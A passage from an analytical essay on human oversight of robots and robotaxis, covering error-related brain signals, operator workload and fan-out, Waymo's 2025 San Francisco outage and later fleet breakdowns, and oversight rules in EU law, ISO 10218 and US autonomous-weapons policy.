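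Slowing the robot down can give the user time for a deliberate correction. The arm that turns towards a vase 50 centimetres away at 0.25 metres per second would reach it in 2 seconds. If an alarm after 0.8 seconds slows the arm to 0.1 metres per second, it reaches the vase after 3.8 seconds. That would leave enough time even for the new gaze selection, which took 2.65 seconds in the earlier example.

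### Faster than the hand?

Salazar-Gomez and colleagues imagined factory supervisors who could tell a robot to stop instantly, without typing a command or pressing a button. The brain's response begins sooner than a hand movement, but the software needs most of that response to recognise it. Pan and colleagues' detector used 800 milliseconds of signal. The eight people who supplied its training data also squeezed a ball whenever they felt an error, typically after about 750 milliseconds, so the brain signal was no faster for someone with a working hand.

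Reading brain signals could still be faster for a person who can't move, or who needs more than a second to select a stop command by gaze. Shorter recordings may also be enough for some errors. In an offline study by Achanccaray and colleagues, an assembly robot crushed or dropped objects, and a window of 250 milliseconds worked best. None of the participants had experience with such robots, so a trained operator's brain might respond differently.

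The user doesn't have to issue a command, but the signal still takes some effort because he has to wear a cap of electrodes and pay attention. Lopes-Dias and colleagues asked participants to keep their eyes fixed on the target, which would stop a user from checking the gripper. DelPreto and colleagues told theirs not to gesture while the software was monitoring for the brain signal, so the quick detector briefly delayed their gestures.

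### Errors that nobody perceives

A system can't use a person's brain signals to detect a mistake that the person has missed. Operators of the simulated lunar arm rarely looked at the gripper when it moved by itself, so a slipping rock might have produced no signal. The review also found that mental arithmetic and boredom weaken the signal.

The person watching the robot must be able to judge what they see. In *Evaluating robotic actions*, a study of training for robot-assisted keyhole surgery, people without medical training watched a robot work on tissue. They needed help to notice subtle faults such as the wrong pressure, so the researchers placed lights along the tissue that stayed lit after a poor action. The brain signal also wouldn't correct a person's error of judgement. If the remote agent in Austin believed that the school bus had no active signals, the agent had no reason to disagree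 when the Waymo car drove on.

Touch can partly replace watching, because someone wearing an exoskeleton feels it stop even when looking away. But Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* that error signals are harder to detect when sight, sound and touch conflict. That could happen if a user feels a cup slipping while the display still shows a secure grip.

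### Surprise and disapproval

The signal may indicate that something was unexpected rather than unwanted, as an experiment by Kumar and colleagues suggests. While users were trying to start a movement, a bar on the screen showed how well the software was reading them, so they could often see a failure coming. The researchers found no characteristic error signal after those failures. The signal appeared only later in the task, when the bar was gone and the failure came without warning.

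A user who has watched his robotic arm clip the vase every morning may therefore disapprove strongly but produce little signal. He may also produce a strong signal when the arm takes an unfamiliar route that happens to be better. Soriano-Segura and colleagues kept errors to 30% of events because people get used to frequent errors and the signal fades. A detector may therefore work worst for users of unreliable robots, who need it most.

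Many experiments can't separate the two explanations, because they compare a sudden event with no event. In Lopes-Dias and colleagues' experiment, the arm jerked upwards in error trials and carried on smoothly in the others. The 2017 experiment made a fairer comparison, since Baxter swung its arm sideways whether it was right or wrong. That experiment had the lower of the two AUCs reported above. Some of the improvement since then may come from easier comparisons as well as better software.

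Designers can reduce the problem by training the detector on movements that are surprising but correct. They can also have the robot show its choice with a familiar gesture, as Baxter did, so that only the choice itself can surprise the person watching.

### A reaction is not a decision

Even a perfect detector of disapproval could interrupt the robot when the person wants it to continue. The man in the wheelchair may flinch as the arm passes close to the vase, then see that it will miss and want it to carry on. He can let it continue by not pressing a head switch, but he can't withhold an error signal. The error signal therefore fails Jiang's test, which requires the person to authorise what software decodes.

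Other brain signals are closer to commands. *Real-Time Mobile Robot Obstacles Detection and Avoidance Through EEG Signals* uses both kinds with a simulated robot. People react involuntarily to the robot's navigation errors, and they steer it themselves by looking at one of several flickering squares. The participants in Zhang and colleagues' household tasks also acted deliberately when they looked away to reject a command.

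Supporters can reply that a signal can be useful without expressing a decision, as a smoke alarm is. Fava and colleagues argue that a false alarm usually causes only an unnecessary correction, while a missed error can spoil the task. This is a good argument for letting an involuntary signal pause the robot, but not for letting it choose a new target, because a wrong correction can do as much harm as the original error. In the 2018 system, the user chose the target with a gesture instead. Since stopping isn't always safe, the user also needs a deliberate way to override the pause.

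Some researchers use the signals to train the robot instead of controlling it live. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) turns signals from 12 people into rewards for a robot arm that is learning to move around obstacles. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) argues that treating each signal as a plain yes or no discards information about how likely an error is. Training tolerates noise better than live control does, since one misread signal among many does little damage. But a user who consistently flinches when the arm takes an unfamiliar but safe route could teach it to avoid that route without meaning to.

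## Operator workload and the number of robots per person

Someone has to notice a robot's mistake before correcting it, whether the correction comes from a head switch, a new gaze selection or a brain signal. A man in a wheelchair may be talking to a visitor when his robot's gripper starts to tip his cup. An agent at Waymo may be helping one car while dozens of others keep driving. The argument for oversight depends on people catching mistakes even when they are busy.

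### Workload, situation awareness and vigilance

*Workload* is how much of a person's mental and physical capacity a task takes up. *Situation awareness* is knowing what is going on. The engineer Mica Endsley divides it into perceiving the things that matter, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next. *Vigilance* is the ability to keep watching for something rare over a long period.

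After the man presses his switch, he has almost nothing to do, so his workload is low. If he can't see that the gripper is holding the cup only by the rim, his situation awareness is poor. After 200 uneventful drinks, he may stop looking at the arm, which is a loss of vigilance.

A low workload score can mean that a person has attention to spare or that they have stopped paying attention. Operators of the simulated lunar arm rated their workload at 18 out of 100 when the arm moved by itself, compared with 33 when they steered it. They were rating how demanding the task felt, and someone who no longer checks the gripper would also call it easy. To distinguish the two, an experimenter has to make the arm fail without warning and count how many people notice.

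Psychologists have run this kind of test on other machines since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double step. The volunteers missed more of the double steps after the first half hour. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave people a flight simulation in which they steered and managed fuel by hand while software watched the engine gauges. They were also supposed to catch any faults the software missed. They caught only about a third of these faults when the software's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing. When watching the gauges was their only job, they caught most of the faults whether or not the reliability changed.

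This is direct evidence against the assumption that operators still oversee automation reliably when they are busy. People could see the faults, but once they had other work, they gave least attention to the part that rarely went wrong. This differs from automation bias, where the person does look. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch and colleagues found the same trade-off more broadly. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when it failed. The loss was greatest when the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing or carrying out actions, as a robot arm does.

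These experiments mostly used gauges and simulated control panels. A tipping cup may catch the eye better than a gauge, and the man cares more about his drink than a volunteer cares about a simulated engine. But neither difference will help him notice a problem unless he is looking in roughly the right direction.

### Choosing a command with busy hands

Testing whether a busy person can give a command is easier than testing whether they notice a fault. In *Concurrent control of natural and robotic limbs through a tactile-encoded brain-computer interface*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 10 able-bodied people over three days. Each wore an electrode cap on the scalp and four small vibrators on the arms, one on each upper arm and forearm. Each vibrator stood for one command. The vibrators buzzed in an unpredictable order, for 200 milliseconds at a time with 200-millisecond gaps, and the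 participant chose a command by concentrating on its vibrator.

The brain produces a peak in voltage called the *P300* between 200 and 500 milliseconds after a rare event that a person is waiting for. The software checked for this peak after each vibrator's buzzes and issued that vibrator's command if it found one. Participants gave commands this way with their hands free and also while tilting a tray with both hands to roll a ball around its four corners.

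| Day | Correct commands, hands free | Correct commands, hands busy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.1% | 53.1% |
| 2 | 77.2% | 56.3% |
| 3 | 79.1% | 69.7% |

By the third day, the difference between the two conditions was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.058). This is only weak evidence that the difference had disappeared, because the study had just 10 participants and the gap was still 9 percentage points. By the information formula used for other channels, a selection that day conveyed about 0.93 bits when participants' hands were free and 0.63 bits when their hands were busy with the ball, about a third less.

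Performance on the ball task did not measurably decline. Jia and colleagues had asked participants to keep a steady pace instead of going as fast as they could, so a small slowdown might not have shown up.

The interface is far too slow for stopping a robot. The software needed 18 buzzes, or 7.2 seconds, before its first decision, and 1.6 seconds for each further attempt. Participants whose hands were busy needed two attempts on average, for a total of 8.8 seconds. An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second would travel 2.2 metres in that time. The interface suits the demonstrated task, in which a person with both hands occupied told one robot arm to pick up a cup and another to drop a straw into it.

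Practice can make a busy person's selections more reliable, although 3 in 10 still failed. The experiment did not test whether the participants, who had to watch the ball to keep it on the tray, would have noticed an arm making a mistake.

### How many robots one person can supervise

A person who supervises several robots is busy by design. The number they can handle at once is the *fan-out*. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work usefully before it needs a person again, and *interaction time* is how long the person then spends on it. The usual estimate is

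*fan-out* = *neglect time* / *interaction time* + 1

If each robot works alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of help, one person can handle seven robots, because they can help the other six while the first works. If each robot works alone for 20 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help, one person can handle only two.

Poor situation awareness reduces the number of robots one person can supervise. A person who turns to a robot after helping six others has to work out where it is and what it was doing. If that takes another 10 seconds, the interaction time doubles to 20 seconds and the fan-out falls from seven to four.

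The formula gives the number of robots a person can keep working, which is more than the number they can watch. With seven robots, each one gets 10 seconds of attention in every 70. If one robot starts to tip a cup at a random moment and the person has 2 seconds to stop it, the person will probably be looking at another robot.

Waymo avoids this problem because its agents answer requests from the cars instead of watching them. Each request comes with an alert, so vigilance matters much less. But the agent starts each request without knowing the scene, and a car that misinterprets a situation with full confidence sends no request. High fan-out therefore depends on the car's ability to detect its own uncertainty.

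With about 43 vehicles per agent and 10 seconds per answer, each car would have to drive for at least 7 minutes between requests for the agent to keep up. A second calculation, based on mileage, suggests that this is easy to achieve. Waymo reported more than 4 million miles a week with about 70 agents on duty, or roughly 340 miles for each hour an agent works. At 10 seconds per answer, an agent can give 360 answers in that hour, so the staff could handle about one request per mile.

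The actual number of requests is not public, as all seven companies questioned by Senator Edward J. Markey's office refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo did tell the senator that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. The ten-second figure is also an assumption, since Waymo describes the average response time only as "a matter of seconds". Some problems take far longer. The news site GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, summarising an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, cites an estimate by Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, that resolving a hold-up takes about 20 minutes on average. An agent who stayed with one stuck car for that long could instead have given 120 ten-second answers.

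### When requests arrive together

An average can look comfortable while cars wait a long time. Suppose one agent takes 10 seconds per answer on average and requests arrive at random. If the requests fill a share ρ of the agent's time, a standard result in queueing theory gives the average wait before the agent starts on a request as

*wait* = 10 seconds × ρ / (1 − ρ)

The average wait is 10 seconds when the agent is busy half the time, 90 seconds at 90% and 190 seconds at 95%. Sharing requests among many agents makes the wait much shorter. In a pool of 70 agents who are each busy 90% of the time, the average wait is under a second because someone is nearly always about to become free.

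A pool works this well only if the requests are independent. A power cut, a flood or a fireworks display gives hundreds of cars the same problem within minutes. If requests then arrive faster than the agents can answer them, the queue grows until the surge ends.

Ten operators who each take 10 seconds per answer can handle 60 requests a minute. If demand jumps from 50 requests a minute to 80, the queue grows by 20 every minute.

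| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 5 | 100 | 1 min 40 s |
| 10 | 200 | 3 min 20 s |
| 15 | 300 | 5 min |

The queue also lasts longer than the surge in demand that caused it. If demand falls back to 50 requests a minute after 10 minutes, the agents can answer only 10 more requests a minute than arrive, so they need another 20 minutes to clear the queue. Demand over those 30 minutes averages 60 requests a minute, which equals the agents' capacity, so a manager who looked only at the average might not see a problem.

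In a real fleet, the queue can't grow forever, because a car waiting for an answer usually sends no new requests. But while it waits in traffic, it can create difficult situations for the cars behind it, which may then send their own requests.

### The San Francisco outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's filing with the California Public Utilities Commission on 30 January (Waymo, 2026) is the most detailed account of what its cars did. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area.

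Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, the car asks a remote agent to confirm that it should proceed and waits for an answer. This worked for the first few hours of the outage. At about 5 p.m., requests began to rise well above their usual number, and agents took longer to answer. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or recalling them to their depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

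During those 11 hours, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. The commission's definition covers stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo argues that only a manual review could show whether each stop required it. Waymo also says that some stops had other causes, such as erratic drivers or ordinary traffic. In over 96% of the 1,593 stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or others had to retrieve the car by hand.

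Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop happened at a dark signal, at least three-quarters of the crossings involved no two-minute wait. The long stops still caused serious trouble, because a car waiting in a junction can block other traffic.

The city's account is harsher. According to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, which the county's transport authority (SFCTA) published after a hearing in March 2026, stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. Its count of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis probably refers to stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars were in the area. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals fits Waymo's filing, because 63 is just under 4% of 1,593.

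The firefighters and dispatchers trying to get the cars moved also had to queue. They could see what was wrong but had no quick way to correct it. Waymo told the hearing that the surge had slowed its hotline for emergency services, and GSMinfo reports that the city's 911 dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) quotes a text from Mayor Daniel Lurie to Waymo's chief executive, sent at 5:46 p.m., about a car blocking a fire engine.

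### Why the agents fell behind

*Saturation*, a 2025 post on the blog Surfing Complexity, interprets the outage as demand exceeding the capacity of the human operators. Waymo's staff gave the same explanation at the hearing, where they admitted that the system was overwhelmed, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*.

The published numbers don't fully explain the backlog. If all 7,000 crossings took place in the 55 minutes between the start of the surge and the suspension, and each crossing prompted one request, agents would have received about 127 requests a minute. Twenty-two agents could handle that load if each answer took 10 seconds. The roughly 70 agents on duty worldwide would fall behind only if answers averaged more than 33 seconds.

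Answers may well have taken that long, because an agent needs more time to judge a dark, crowded junction than to say whether a cone closes a lane. Cars may also have sent repeated requests or requests about other things. The staff were also serving other cities, and Waymo matches each request only with agents certified for that type. The filing doesn't give the number of requests or how long agents took to answer, so nobody outside the company can tell which of these factors mattered most.

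A network failure is another possible cause. Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the blackout had interrupted mobile service, and CBS News states that the cars lost contact when the 5G network went down. Waymo doesn't mention this in its filing. The cause matters because extra agents can shorten a queue but can't help a car that has lost its connection.

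Even a good connection adds some delay. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked the seven companies how long a message takes to travel one way between a car and its remote staff.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not published |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
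| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not published | Not published |

The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. Its concern is reasonable where an outdated picture could mislead an agent. On the evening of the outage, though, the wait for an answer mattered far more than the transmission delay. A two-minute stop is 240 times as long as the half-second round trip to Waymo's centres abroad.

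### More staff

Cummings, who has advised the US road safety regulator, thinks the outage shows that remote operations should be strengthened. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Cummings argues that remote staff are there for when the automated system does not respond as it should, so the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure a backup is available in a catastrophic failure. Cummings and Philip Koopman both want companies to be required to get additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

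With more staff, a person could still make the decision at each junction and have time to look properly, but this would be expensive. In the earlier example, keeping up with 80 requests a minute takes 14 agents instead of 10, and on a normal day those 14 would be busy only 60% of the time. A real disaster could multiply demand by much more than 1.6. The agents would also be answering hundreds of nearly identical questions, almost always with "yes", which would make it easy to press "yes" out of habit.

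Preparation can partly make up for a shortage of operators. In its reply to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Zoox said that it tracks its operators' workload in real time. If they are close to their limit, it brings in more staff, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the fleet may be the most useful measure in a surge because it cuts demand at once, provided the company acts before the cars get stuck. Waymo can also move work between its four centres, but that doesn't help when all of them are busy.

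Tired agents also need relief. May Mobility requires a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Waymo lets agents log out whenever they feel fatigued and automatically reassigns their tasks. This is sensible on an ordinary day, but in a crisis it lengthens the other agents' queues.

### Fewer questions

Waymo responded mainly by reducing how often its cars request confirmation. It said its confirmation rules dated from its early deployment, when it was especially cautious, and no longer suited the size of its fleet. Its staff can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces their requests about dark traffic signals. An internal alert also warns the company when such requests suddenly increase.

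Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that less human involvement would make the service safer. He believes the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and blames regulators for requiring one.

Waymo has a strong case for removing questions to remote agents about dark traffic lights. The correct behaviour follows a simple rule, the cars usually applied it without help, and a person whose answer comes after two minutes has little control. Removing these questions also frees agents for cases that need judgement. Remote answers don't guarantee safety either. The car that passed the school bus in Austin had stopped correctly until an agent gave it a wrong answer.

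If a car doesn't request help, nobody gets the chance to stop it when it is confidently wrong. A person who marks a blackout on a map makes one decision for every car in the area, without seeing any of the junctions. This is still oversight, but it is more like setting a policy than supervising a robot, and a mistake affects hundreds of cars at once. Fewer requests are an improvement only if the cars have become better at handling the situations in which they no longer request help. Motional told the senator that unusual static obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now make up about 6%. This suggests that its software has improved at avoiding them, but these percentages don't show how many requests remain or how many the cars should have made.

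In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues for judging whether the robotaxi and remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination. This test applies to both approaches. A company could pass it with many assistants or few, but it would have to show how the combination performs when hundreds of cars need help at once. The cars would also need somewhere safe to wait. If a car can pull over by itself, a slow answer delays its passenger, but if it is stopped in the middle of a junction, the same wait can hold up an ambulance.

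### Later breakdowns

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, some in the middle lanes of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. The Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes a passenger who was told on screen that help would arrive within five minutes. Nobody came, and an SOS call brought only another assurance that staff were on their way, so the passenger opened the door and left.

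The police spoke only of a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the stoppage to a rule that made the cars stop on the spot when they lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers. It also reports several rear-end collisions and a passenger trapped for nearly two hours. Baidu had still not published the cause by early September, when the service had partly restarted, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

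If the cars did lose contact, a larger remote staff could not have directed them. Backup connections might have helped, as Cummings's argument implies, and the ability to leave the road without instructions would have helped too. The Wuhan incident is therefore better evidence that cars need a safe way to stop than that they need more remote agents or should send fewer requests for help.

ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports a further incident in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, in which dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in traffic after a fireworks display and some ran out of power and needed towing. Waymo blamed part of the congestion on unplanned road closures. Its new blackout setting did not help because dark signals were not the problem, and remote agents cannot recharge a car. Preventing the problem required someone to decide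 earlier to keep cars away from the area or send them to charge.

The same night showed the risk of a car that keeps driving. In Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home*, a car with a passenger inside drives into a junction and tips over a large burning firework, which then fires towards cars, homes and people on the pavement. Waymo reported no injuries. It is not known whether the car asked for advice, but if it did not, a large and well-rested staff would have made no difference.

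A storm on 18 November 2026 tested the tactic of shrinking the fleet. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, Waymo said it tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at about 11 a.m. Waymo had no such time to prepare for the substation fire. Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction, and water disabled or stranded others. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several cars caused traffic jams. Shrinking the fleet leaves fewer cars for each agent to help, but a flood can still affect every car that remains on the road.

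## What law and ethics require of human oversight

The powers to choose, confirm and stop are only part of human oversight. Lawmakers and philosophers also set conditions on what the person knows and on how the machine behaves when the person can't help. For example, a remote agent may have a working connection, a short queue and a stop command, but still know too little about a flooded junction to oversee the car stuck in it.

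| Rule | Machines it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | AI in certain regulated products, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Most machines, including mobile ones that work by themselves, but not cars | 20 January 2027 |
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Current edition published in 2025 |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Weapons with autonomous functions | 25 January 2023 |

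### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest rules are for *high-risk* systems, which can seriously affect people's safety or rights. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of such a system must enable the people who oversee it to:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice malfunctions
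- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Selection and confirmation alone would not meet these conditions. The man in the wheelchair can disregard the system's proposal by not pressing his switch, and the outline around the cup helps him interpret it. But he also needs a stop he can operate himself, and only his carer could use a red button on the base of the arm. The stop must leave the arm in a safe state, so freezing the arm while it tilts hot coffee over his lap would not be enough. The lunar arm would not meet the conditions either if the Act applied to it, because He and colleagues describe no way to cancel a movement after confirming it.

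The condition on automation bias is the easiest to meet formally. A warning in the manual might make the man aware of the tendency without changing how carefully he checks the outline. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so compliance is hard to judge. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses this problem. Article 14 requires a second person's confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in camera footage, and allows exceptions for police and border control.

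The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delays the human oversight requirements in Article 14 of the EU AI Act until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) counts AI-enabled medical devices among those products. A system put on the market before the relevant date generally stays exempt unless its design changes significantly.

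Article 14 may not apply to the wheelchair arm. It covers AI in a medical device only if an outside body must assess the device, but manufacturers of the lowest-risk devices, which include most powered wheelchairs, certify their own products. The Commission can also limit the oversight requirement where medical device law already gives equal protection.

The amending law also took machinery out of Article 14's direct scope. Driverless cars were already outside it, because EU vehicle law covers them, and the Act exempts military systems altogether. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from the technology industry, welcomed the change because it spares manufacturers a second assessment, but complained that medical devices were not included. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers* objects that workers can die when safety software fails.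 The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the effect of the change will depend on the content of those requirements.

### Three commands and a full view

The EU Machinery Regulation already contains a rule for supervising a machine with only a few commands. It defines *autonomous mobile machinery*, such as a driverless tractor, as mobile machinery that can carry out its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement. If such a machine has a remote supervisor, the *supervisory function* may let that person only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state.

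Choosing among three commands takes at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, so nearly any channel could carry them. The information sent to the supervisor is more demanding, because it must include a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and surroundings, and an alert when a danger requires intervention. The commands must not work unless the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or by camera.

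The supervisor could therefore use a gaze interface or a single switch, but the permitted actions do not include picking a new target. A manufacturer who wanted to offer target selection would have to treat it as a separate control and show that it was safe. The restriction makes sense because telling a robot to stop by mistake usually does less harm than telling it to fetch something by mistake.

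The regulation also requires the machine to perform its safety functions by itself, even while following a supervisor's orders. A similar rule for driverless cars would have made the agent's wrong answer in Austin less dangerous.

Another provision requires that the machine be unable to operate while the supervisory function is inactive. This is a sensible default for a tractor in a field, but it would work badly on roads. A similar rule reportedly left Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan.

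### The industrial robot standard

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 revision added guidance, previously published separately, on robots that share a workspace with people. The standard requires an emergency stop that overrides other commands and a protective stop that sensors can trigger. In reduced-speed manual mode, a robot may move at no more than 25 centimetres per second, and only while a person holds a switch called an *enabling device*.

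The standard covers machines like the assembly robot that people directed by gaze in Shahid and colleagues' study. It mostly addresses how the robot could harm people nearby, so a worker could probably request parts by gaze as long as the other safeguards worked. Gaze could not plausibly serve as the emergency stop, because engineers usually require an industrial robot's safety functions to have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and eye trackers are far less reliable than that.

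The standard excludes aids for people with disabilities, as well as space and military robots. It is still a useful model for an assistive arm, because it keeps the stop independent of the equipment that reads the user's choices.

### Selecting a target for a weapon

US policy on autonomous weapons gives a human selection more legal weight than any of the European rules do. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

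The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input. Senior officials must approve it before development and again before use, with some exceptions, mostly for defence against incoming attacks. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, and it does not need this review. It may still find and identify possible targets, propose them to the operator, decide when to fire and steer itself to the target.

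A selection interface could satisfy this rule, and the operator's selection keeps the weapon in the less regulated category. The operator doesn't need to be able to call the weapon back, since the definition includes "fire and forget" missiles. But an *operator-supervised* weapon picks its own targets, and the directive requires that its operator be able to end an attack before it causes unacceptable damage. The correction window therefore has to be long enough for a person to use.

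CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, noted that US policy had never required a "human in the loop". The 2023 directive doesn't require one either, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. In a revised targeting doctrine from April 2026, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing the department's practice, which it could change without breaking the directive.

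In June 2026 the White House ordered an update to the directive within 90 days (*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026), and it is unclear whether the department has issued one. US senator Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary that a rapid update could leave commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement over force. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes continuing disagreement about what "autonomous weapon" means.

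### Meaningful human control

These rules list powers and safeguards but give no general account of what it means to control a machine. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Campaigners and diplomats had been demanding "meaningful human control" of weapons for several years without agreeing on a definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for it, adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action when the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons and is their own.

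Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of its designers and users, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. One way to test this is to change a reason and see whether the behaviour changes. If a visitor's hand is resting beside the cup, the arm should wait or go round the hand. The learned policies in *ManipScope* that moved the same block whatever the instruction named would fail this test, even when they moved the right block.

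Under the *tracing* condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must understand what the system can do and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects.

On this account, control doesn't depend on how many commands a person gives. A planner that keeps a cup level to prevent scalds may give a user with a tremor more control than a joystick that transmits the tremor. A low-bandwidth input is therefore acceptable if the software already accounts for the reasons the user can't express through it. But someone who approves every prompt without understanding what will follow has little control.

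Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later refined the account by distinguishing reasons close to an action, such as "grasp this cup", from more distant ones, such as "have a drink without getting burnt". A robot arm that tracks only the close reason will bring the cup even if it holds boiling tea.

The account is less helpful when people's reasons conflict. If a passenger wants the car to hurry and a child wants to cross the road, only a further moral argument can settle whose reasons the car should track. The tracing condition may also be too easy to meet, since a company could point to one well-trained engineer who understands the system even if none of its operators do.

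### Can people do what the rules assume?

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks that many oversight rules rest on a mistake about human abilities. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and criticised the reasoning behind them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A policy permits a risky algorithm on condition that a person oversees it.
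2. The condition makes the algorithm safer only if that person can recognise its mistakes and overrule them.
3. Experiments show that people do this badly, accepting wrong advice and overruling good advice.
4. The condition therefore provides little protection, but it makes the algorithm look acceptable and lets the institution shift responsibility to the overseer.

Green concludes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, then produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works.

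Research on machines also provides good support for the claim about human ability. In the 1993 flight simulation, for example, busy people missed most of the faults that consistently reliable software had overlooked. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that people trust accurate systems more, which makes them less likely to notice when those systems fail. The post goes too far in claiming that Article 14 doesn't acknowledge such problems, because the article names automation bias, although naming the bias doesn't make people resist it.

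The claim is weaker for some robot tasks. Green's evidence comes largely from predictions that the overseer can't check at the time, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, whereas a robot's user can see that the outline is around the sugar bowl. The same simulation also showed that overseers do better when watching is their only job.

Defenders of the European rules can also dispute how much those rules depend on the overseer. Article 14 is one of several requirements for high-risk systems, and it particularly addresses risks that remain after the provider has met the others. The Machinery Regulation goes further by requiring the machine to carry out its own safety functions. Green's argument is therefore strongest against a company that uses a human overseer as a reason to leave out a technical safeguard.

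His demand for evidence survives these replies. A manufacturer could meet it by reporting how many hidden faults users caught during ordinary tasks.

### Who gets the blame

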